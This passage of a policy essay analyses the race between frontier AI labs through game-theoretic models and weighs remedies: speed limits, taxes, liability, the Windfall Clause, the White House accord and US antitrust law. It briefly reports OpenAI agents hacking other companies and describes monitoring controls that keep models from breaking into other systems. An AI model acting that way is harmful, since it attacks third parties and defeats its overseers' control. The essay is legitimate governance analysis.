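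Delays can be informative too. In 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. It didn't prevent the race, which began when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei also said Anthropic's commitments had held up pretty well so far, but in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A past sacrifice shows what a lab cared about at the time, but its rivals need to know what it will do in the future.

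It can also be hard to tell how much a lab has sacrificed. Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reported to be seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so the decision may not have left it short of money. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its six-week delay in November. Even a lab that intended to keep racing might choose a delay if it gained at least as much as it lost.

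Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, made a clearer sacrifice when he left the industry in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His resignation is good evidence of what he believed. It shows that someone who had worked at both companies didn't trust them, but not how they would behave under an agreement.

### Do established labs want protection from competitors?

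Some critics think the calls for a slowdown are an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves instead of the public. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that days before its June call, Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion.

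Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more moderate criticism. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and doesn't want the winner to decide how fast everyone develops AI.

Under the patent-race formula, established labs gain from rules that are much harder for newcomers to meet, and can lose from rules that burden every lab equally. If five equal labs compete for a prize of 100, each expects a profit of 4. If four of them already meet a new safety standard and the fifth can't, the fifth leaves and the others expect 6.25 each. But if meeting the standard costs every lab 5, one leaves and the other four expect only 1.25 each.

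Some of the policies Anthropic supports would hold back its competitors. After the September essay, its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign a letter supporting open-weight models and instead asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is one way rivals catch up. The company replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

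Other proposals would mainly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals. Heck also wanted a law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to significantly more powerful models, so a small company with an older model could use the time to catch up. A leader that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for that. More than half of the people who signed the July statement on its first day worked outside Anthropic, though mostly at other large companies.

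A company can want protection and still be right about the danger. Its motives matter most in settling the details of a rule, such as which models it covers and who pays for the tests. Karpf's objection is strongest here, because a lab could sincerely want a slower race and still prefer details that favour it.

### China and others who haven't agreed

Even labs that kept their word couldn't go slowly for long if capable rivals carried on at full speed. China is the main practical obstacle, and the evidence on how close it is to catching up is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear Chinese labs are closing the gap. But leading Chinese labs have far less computing power, and the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped.

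Suppose American labs drop to half speed while Chinese labs continue as before. A four-month lead would last eight months, and a one-year lead would last two years. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models, Chinese labs would slow down too, and these times would double. American labs could therefore slow down for a while without falling behind, but an open-ended pause would need China's agreement.

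Amodei's answer is to restrict chips. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was worried because DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering of the top American labs. But he argued that a lab with more chips can always build a better model, however cheap AI becomes. At Davos he said that he and Hassabis could settle the pace between them once chip sales to China ended. Heck's request in September suggests that the United States still hadn't ended them.

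In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If a small lead matters less than Amodei thinks, American labs can give up some of it for safety.

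An agreement with China would also need verification. Anthropic cites the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent, but admits that such arrangements took decades to build. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs have many other uses. Mowshowitz's post on the July statement includes a suggestion that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, which would at least keep the number of parties small. No agreement could recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

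But competition with China can't explain why American labs haven't agreed on a short delay among themselves. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up only about a third of a four-month lead, yet no American rival matched it. Antitrust law may be part of the reason, since one OpenAI signatory of the July statement listed it among the difficulties of coordinating. However, labs can also delay without making an agreement.

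### The White House accord

The labs did sign a joint commitment on 29 September, but it sets no limit on speed. Six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

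1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

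The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, but it creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

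If frontier AI is a commons problem, we should expect labs to carry out the parts of an accord that protect themselves. A lab whose model hacks another company faces lawsuits and embarrassment, so it has reason to prevent that even without an accord. It has less reason to pay for biological safeguards that mostly protect the public. The possibility of tougher laws gives labs some incentive to comply, but a law would burden the whole industry, and each lab considers only its own share of that burden.

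In a patent race, labs would sign the accord because it doesn't change the prize and no lab loses its place by signing. They would then keep the audits quick, especially when a rival was close. Extra safety work wouldn't necessarily slow the race either. In Gan's model, more safety research removes most of the danger only when a common rule also limits speed.

The accord could do the most good in an assurance game, where labs might learn from audits that their rivals were being careful. But the auditors report to the board of the company they audit. Unless companies publish the findings or share them at their meetings, a lab will learn little about its rivals and have no more reason to trust them. And because the audits cover safety controls, even published findings might not reveal how fast a lab was developing AI.

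News organisations have reported little about how the companies are carrying out the accord. Neither Mascellino nor Basu, writing the day after the signing, names an auditor or a deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators 17 days earlier, and Anthropic had been moving engineers into security since April, so neither resulted from the accord.

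## Which interventions does each model recommend?

The commons model suggests making labs pay for the danger they create for others. The patent race model suggests reducing what a lab wins by finishing first, and the assurance model suggests giving labs more reason to trust their rivals. The White House accord commits labs to checking their safety work, but it does not reduce what they gain from speed.

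A regulator doesn't always have to know which model is right. In both of the two-lab games set out earlier, charging each lab slightly more than 1 for going Fast would lead both to choose Careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, Fast always yields a payoff 1 higher than Careful, so the charge makes Careful the better choice. In the assurance game, Fast has that advantage only when the rival also goes Fast, and the same charge removes it.

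### Charging labs for shared danger

A binding limit on the speed of development delays every lab at once, so no lab loses its place in the race. Companies sometimes ask for binding rules themselves. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2018 call for a law requiring every company to guard against misuse of facial recognition. Without such a law, a company might never recover the cost of its safeguards.

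The limit has to cover every lab that could take the lead, and the regulator has to be able to catch cheats, because a lab that secretly went faster would improve its odds of winning.

Fear of foreign rivals can stop a government from setting any limit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules to win a race, because leads are so short. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But short leads also weaken a limit adopted by only one country, because that country's rivals would soon reach the capability the limit was meant to delay.

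A tax lets each lab choose its own pace but makes speed more expensive. It could apply to the computing power used for capability research, which is easier to measure than danger. In a pure commons problem, a tax equal to the harm a lab does to others would be enough. If labs are also competing for a prize, that tax would be too low. On Gan's numbers, holding labs to the pace of the common rule would take a tax of about 2.7 percent of a lab's expected value for every month by which it sped up. About 0.2 percentage points reflect the danger to other labs, and the remaining 2.5 offset the lab's better chance of winning.

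Liability charges a lab after the harm has happened, so nobody has to estimate the danger in advance. It works if victims can trace the harm to the lab and the lab can afford to pay. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost $50 trillion. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the lab can't lose more than its $1 trillion, so its expected liability is $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it. For smaller harms, liability can also be too strict. Choi and colleagues found that a firm may wait too long if it pays for all the harm but customers get much of the benefit.

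Governments can also fund safety research that labs have too little reason to fund on their own. Every lab benefits if the results are public and labs can apply them cheaply. But Stafford and colleagues showed that such research can backfire if it makes a powerful system just safe enough that someone chooses to deploy it.

Labs could instead monitor one another, like the fishing communities Ostrom studied. This works if members can see each other's conduct and would lose more from expulsion than they would gain by cheating. Suppose membership in a joint safety body is worth 2 a year to a lab, and cheating would bring a one-time gain of 5. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the lab would lose 20 if permanently expelled, so it doesn't cheat. If it expects the race to end in two years, it would lose less than 4, so it cheats. The members also share an interest in lenient rules, because most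 of the people at risk are outside the group.

### Shrinking the prize for arriving first

In the contest model, labs spend more when the gap between the first and second prizes is larger. If two equal labs compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing, each spends 25. If the winner has to give the loser 40, the gap falls to 20 and each spends 5. A smaller gap also discourages useful research, which is a drawback if private research is already too low.

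#### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed sharing the prize through a Windfall Clause, under which labs promise to give a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a lab can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety.

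The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A second number, *d*, measures how much the labs dislike the gift. At *d* = 0 they value it as much as winning the money themselves, and at *d* = 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the enmity between labs by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

The winner and the losers value the gift equally, so a larger gift narrows the gap between winning and losing. The clause also multiplies everyone's payoff by 1 − τ*d*, but this doesn't affect how much safety a lab chooses.

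Suppose two labs have an enmity of 0.5, µ is 2 and *d* is 0.2. The labs sign before they know who is ahead, and learn each other's capabilities during the race.

| Share of the prize given away | Enmity after the clause | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff of each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| **Half** | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| **All** | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Both labs do best by giving away everything, because they value the gift and no longer risk a disaster. They prefer a full pledge to no clause as long as *d* is below about 0.42. With five labs and an enmity of 1, that limit rises to 0.93, because the race without a clause is then very dangerous. Bova and colleagues find that labs usually gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous.

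A lab might want to leave once it knows it is ahead. If *d* is 0.4, a leader that would choose a safety level of 0.3 without the clause would still sign, because a pledge of about 80 percent would allow it to be completely safe and raise its payoff from 0.30 to 0.68. But a leader that was already safe would gain nothing by signing. Bova and colleagues conclude that labs would rarely want to abandon an early clause, though the leader would often like to weaken it.

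The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no lab puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first. Collecting the money is the harder problem because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company with such enormous profits might be able to obstruct the courts. Labs may also be racing for power or fame, which are hard to share by contract.

#### Joint projects and promises to help

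Labs that work together on one system have no reason to race each other, and they take into account the danger to all members. But a joint project has to include most of the serious contestants. If five equal labs compete for a prize of 100, each expects a profit of 4. If two of them merge, four contestants remain, and the merged lab expects 6.25, less than the combined 8 the two expected separately. Three labs would also lose slightly by merging, with 11.1 instead of 12. Four would gain, with 25 instead of 16. Small groups may therefore never form, even if a large one would benefit all its members.

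A lab can also promise to help a rival that is close to winning. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Such a promise could prevent the most intense part of a patent race, when the firms are level near the end.

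A promise by trailing labs to drop out of the race works only if labs agree on who is ahead and trust that lab to be careful. With the top labs a few months apart, each could argue that it was the leader. The promise also makes an early lead more valuable. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a patent that forced the follower out after the first stage made both firms work harder in that stage, and the promise could have the same effect.

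### Giving labs reason to trust each other

Verification raises a lab's confidence that its rivals are holding back. After OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July, Fortune (2026) reported that labs wanted a neutral, government-backed system that could confirm that labs had slowed down and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Such a system would have to measure the speed of development as well as safety.

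*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other labs pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate, and work resumes when the model meets agreed safety standards. The scheme depends on tests that detect a danger before it does harm. It could also tempt labs to make their models look weaker in tests, because admitting a failure would hurt them.

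Labs could also report quickly when an internal model reaches an agreed level of capability, which would give a lab that cheats less time to build a lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's examples, pacing fails once the lag exceeds a limit of between one and seven months, depending on the danger. Prompt reporting wouldn't stop a lab that would race even if it knew its rivals were holding back.

#### Commitments that wait for others

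In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the fact that labs doubted their rivals would follow.

A conditional commitment, which economists call an assurance contract, avoids that problem because it binds a lab only once its rivals have signed too. In the assurance game, a lab that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs. If the rival refuses, the lab can still go Fast and get 2, as it would have without signing. It therefore risks nothing by signing, even if it doesn't trust its rival.

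Labs in an assurance game would sign an agreement and keep it voluntarily as long as they could see that others were keeping it. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign, but a court or regulator would have to enforce the agreement.

Choosing how many signatures to require is difficult. In the earlier example of an accident-reporting system that needs three of five labs, the two labs that stay out do better than the three that join, so each lab hopes that others will sign instead. Requiring all five removes the temptation to stay out but allows one lab to block the agreement. A possible compromise is to require signatures only from the labs close enough to take the lead during the slowdown.

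### A fee-funded matchmaker

Taxes and speed limits need an authority that labs can't ignore, and no such authority exists worldwide. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that labs would use voluntarily. It would match labs that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or technical discoveries, and charge them a fee to fund alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm an activity does to others.

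Suppose sharing would be worth 20 in total to two labs, but finding a suitable partner and negotiating a contract would cost them 24, so they don't make the deal on their own. A matchmaker could make it worthwhile by removing those costs, but the deal would also bring AGI closer. If it raised the chance of a disaster by 4 percentage points, and a disaster would cost 200, the right fee would be 8. Each lab would still gain 6 if they split the remainder equally.

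Once introduced, the two labs could bypass the matchmaker on their next deal and save 4 each. Kapelko proposes excluding labs that do this. An excluded lab would lose 6 on every future deal, so the threat works if labs expect to make more deals soon. Diamond dealers have used similar threats to keep each other honest.

The fee is harder to set if a disaster would be much worse. If a disaster cost 1,000, the right fee would be 40, twice what the labs gain by sharing. The labs would refuse the deal, which is the right result, but the research fund would receive nothing. Kapelko expects the gains from sharing to far exceed any reasonable fee, which is doubtful for a technology dangerous enough to need the mechanism.

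The fund's research could also speed up the race, since many methods for making AI more reliable make it more capable too. Kapelko shows that if too much of the money speeds up the race, arranging more deals doesn't solve the problem. The matchmaker would therefore have to choose research that improves safety without improving capability.

Even good research might have to make AGI very likely to be safe before it achieved Kapelko's aim, which is to eliminate the range in which, according to Tan, labs deploy AGI at an expected loss because they fear coming second. With Tan's deployment cost of 8 and disaster cost of 100, and with 10 percent of the prize going to the runner-up, that range disappears only once AGI is at least 99 percent likely to be safe. If the runner-up received 40 percent, 84 percent would be enough. If the winner took everything, the range would remain as long as there was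 any chance of disaster. The matchmaker would therefore work much better alongside a policy that shared the prize.

### Where the remedies conflict

Transparency helps labs that have agreed to go slower, because they can detect cheating sooner. Without an agreement, labs that learn they are nearly tied may cut safety further, as in the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. Labs could reduce this risk by first agreeing on a pace and then reporting their progress to an evaluator, which would tell the others only if a lab exceeded that pace.

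Having fewer labs usually weakens the race and makes an agreement easier to check, but it isn't always safer, since two rivals are the most dangerous number in Polborn's model. It also concentrates control over AI, a drawback that Gan's model doesn't measure. A government that allowed the leading labs to merge would need some other way to restrain them, such as outside inspectors and limits on how they used their systems.

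Limits on computing power may not make labs safer, since in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues they lower the risk only when many firms compete. A limit that applied only to the leader could let its rivals catch up. Chip restrictions on laggards would instead widen the lead, which might give the leader room to slow down, but they would also give the laggards more reason to build their own chips.

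Labs may respond to better safety research by developing AI faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same pace. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tests, faster development cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain, so safety research is still worth funding on these numbers.

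In Gan's examples, restraint by one lab achieves less than a third of what a common rule would. Small acts of restraint may not influence rivals at all. If one of the three labs slows slightly, the others keep the same speed when the prize makes up half of the industry's value. They slow slightly too when it makes up more than half, and speed up when it makes up less.

### What does US competition law allow?

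Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to restrict output usually belong in that category. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause that way, since labs would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

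Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public.

The legal risk depends on how labs arrange a slowdown.

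| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| **One lab pauses alone** | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| **Labs develop joint safety standards** | Rule of reason, if the work qualifies under the law on cooperative research |
| **Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses** | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test still restricts another lab's output |
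| **Labs agree with each other to pause** | Possibly illegal per se |
| **A law requires every lab to pause** | Little risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause effective also make it legally risky. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating are all evidence of an agreement between competitors. A pause by one lab carries the least legal risk but also does the least to slow the race.

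This suspicion makes sense if frontier AI is an ordinary patent race. The two firms in the earlier numerical example gained by slowing down together, while their customers waited twice as long for the invention. Competition law exists to stop agreements like that. But if speed also endangers the public, the same agreement could leave almost everyone better off.

Joint safety standards carry less antitrust risk. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards work under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, recommends going further and giving safety testing and standards explicit legal protection where appropriate. But the department has argued that sharing information can break the law even without proof of an agreement on prices, according to the law firm Arnold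 & Porter (2026). That could affect a system in which labs report their progress to rivals.

#### The lawsuit and the proposed exemptions

Calls for a slowdown have already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the labs of agreeing to slow down, mainly through public statements their leaders made on 12 September. The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own. Public support for a general aim is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract, but the threat of a lawsuit can still discourage cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damages.

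Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem in his September essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that labs didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation, since sharing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pace of development.

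In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would protect companies that share information about the risks of frontier models. Google supported it, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). As PolicyRisk summarises the bill, companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them, and price fixing would remain illegal.

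The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered by Representative Latta of Ohio, came closer to addressing pacing. It would also protect companies that exchanged information solely to coordinate on reducing security risks through delay. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption at an earlier stage of that year's defence bill.

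Regulators have been hostile to a broader exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

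Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. For example, the Justice Department could issue a business review letter telling labs in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another thought the labs had shown that they wouldn't protect the public on their own, and preferred direct regulation.

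A favourable letter would reduce the risk of a federal case, but it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Felstead therefore thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring labs to stop at specified capability levels, but considers one unlikely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could clarify how they would treat a pause.

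### Comparing the instruments

The last column shows which instruments help under all three models and which can do harm if a policymaker has chosen the wrong model. Any instrument that slows development also has a downside if the danger turns out to be low.

| Instrument | Commons problem | Patent race | Assurance game | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common speed limit with inspections** | Protects everyone from each lab's speed | Slows labs without changing who leads | Removes doubt about rivals | **Helps under all three** |
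| **Tax on capability research** | Charges labs for danger to others | Works if it also offsets the prize | Reduces the trust a lab needs | **Helps under all three** |
| **Liability** | Works for harms a lab can afford | Makes careless speed less profitable | Reduces the trust a lab needs | **Helps under all three**, but weak against catastrophe |
| **Commitment that starts when all rivals sign** | Works if someone enforces it | Works if someone enforces it | Works if labs can see compliance | **Helps under all three**, with enforcement |
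| **Public safety research** | Supplies what labs underfund | Labs speed up and lose part of the gain | Makes a slower pace less costly | **Can do harm** if it makes a riskier system tempting |
| **Monitoring by the labs themselves** | Protects members more than the public | Can hide a cartel | Builds trust | **Can do harm** |
| **Windfall Clause** | Does little about harm to outsiders | Reduces the gain from winning | Makes being Careful alone less costly | Helps mainly under two |
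| **Joint project** | Members count the danger to each other | Ends the race if most labs join | Leaves fewer labs to trust | **Can do harm** by concentrating power |
| **Promise to assist a leader** | Does little about the leader's own danger | Calms the finish but intensifies the start | Works if labs trust the leader | **Can do harm** |
| **Verification without a speed limit** | Changes little | Changes little | Supports mutual restraint | Helps mainly under one |
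| **Disclosure of internal capabilities** | Changes little | Can make a close race more dangerous | Exposes cheating sooner | **Can do harm** |
| **Fee-funded matchmaker** | Works if the fee covers the added danger | Can speed up the race | Creates contact but doesn't prove restraint | **Can do harm** |
| **Limit on computing power** | Slows the growth of danger | Can raise risk when few labs compete | Does little for trust by itself | **Can do harm** |
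| **Restraint by one lab** | Removes part of the danger | Rivals may speed up | Can lead others to follow | Helps less than a common rule |
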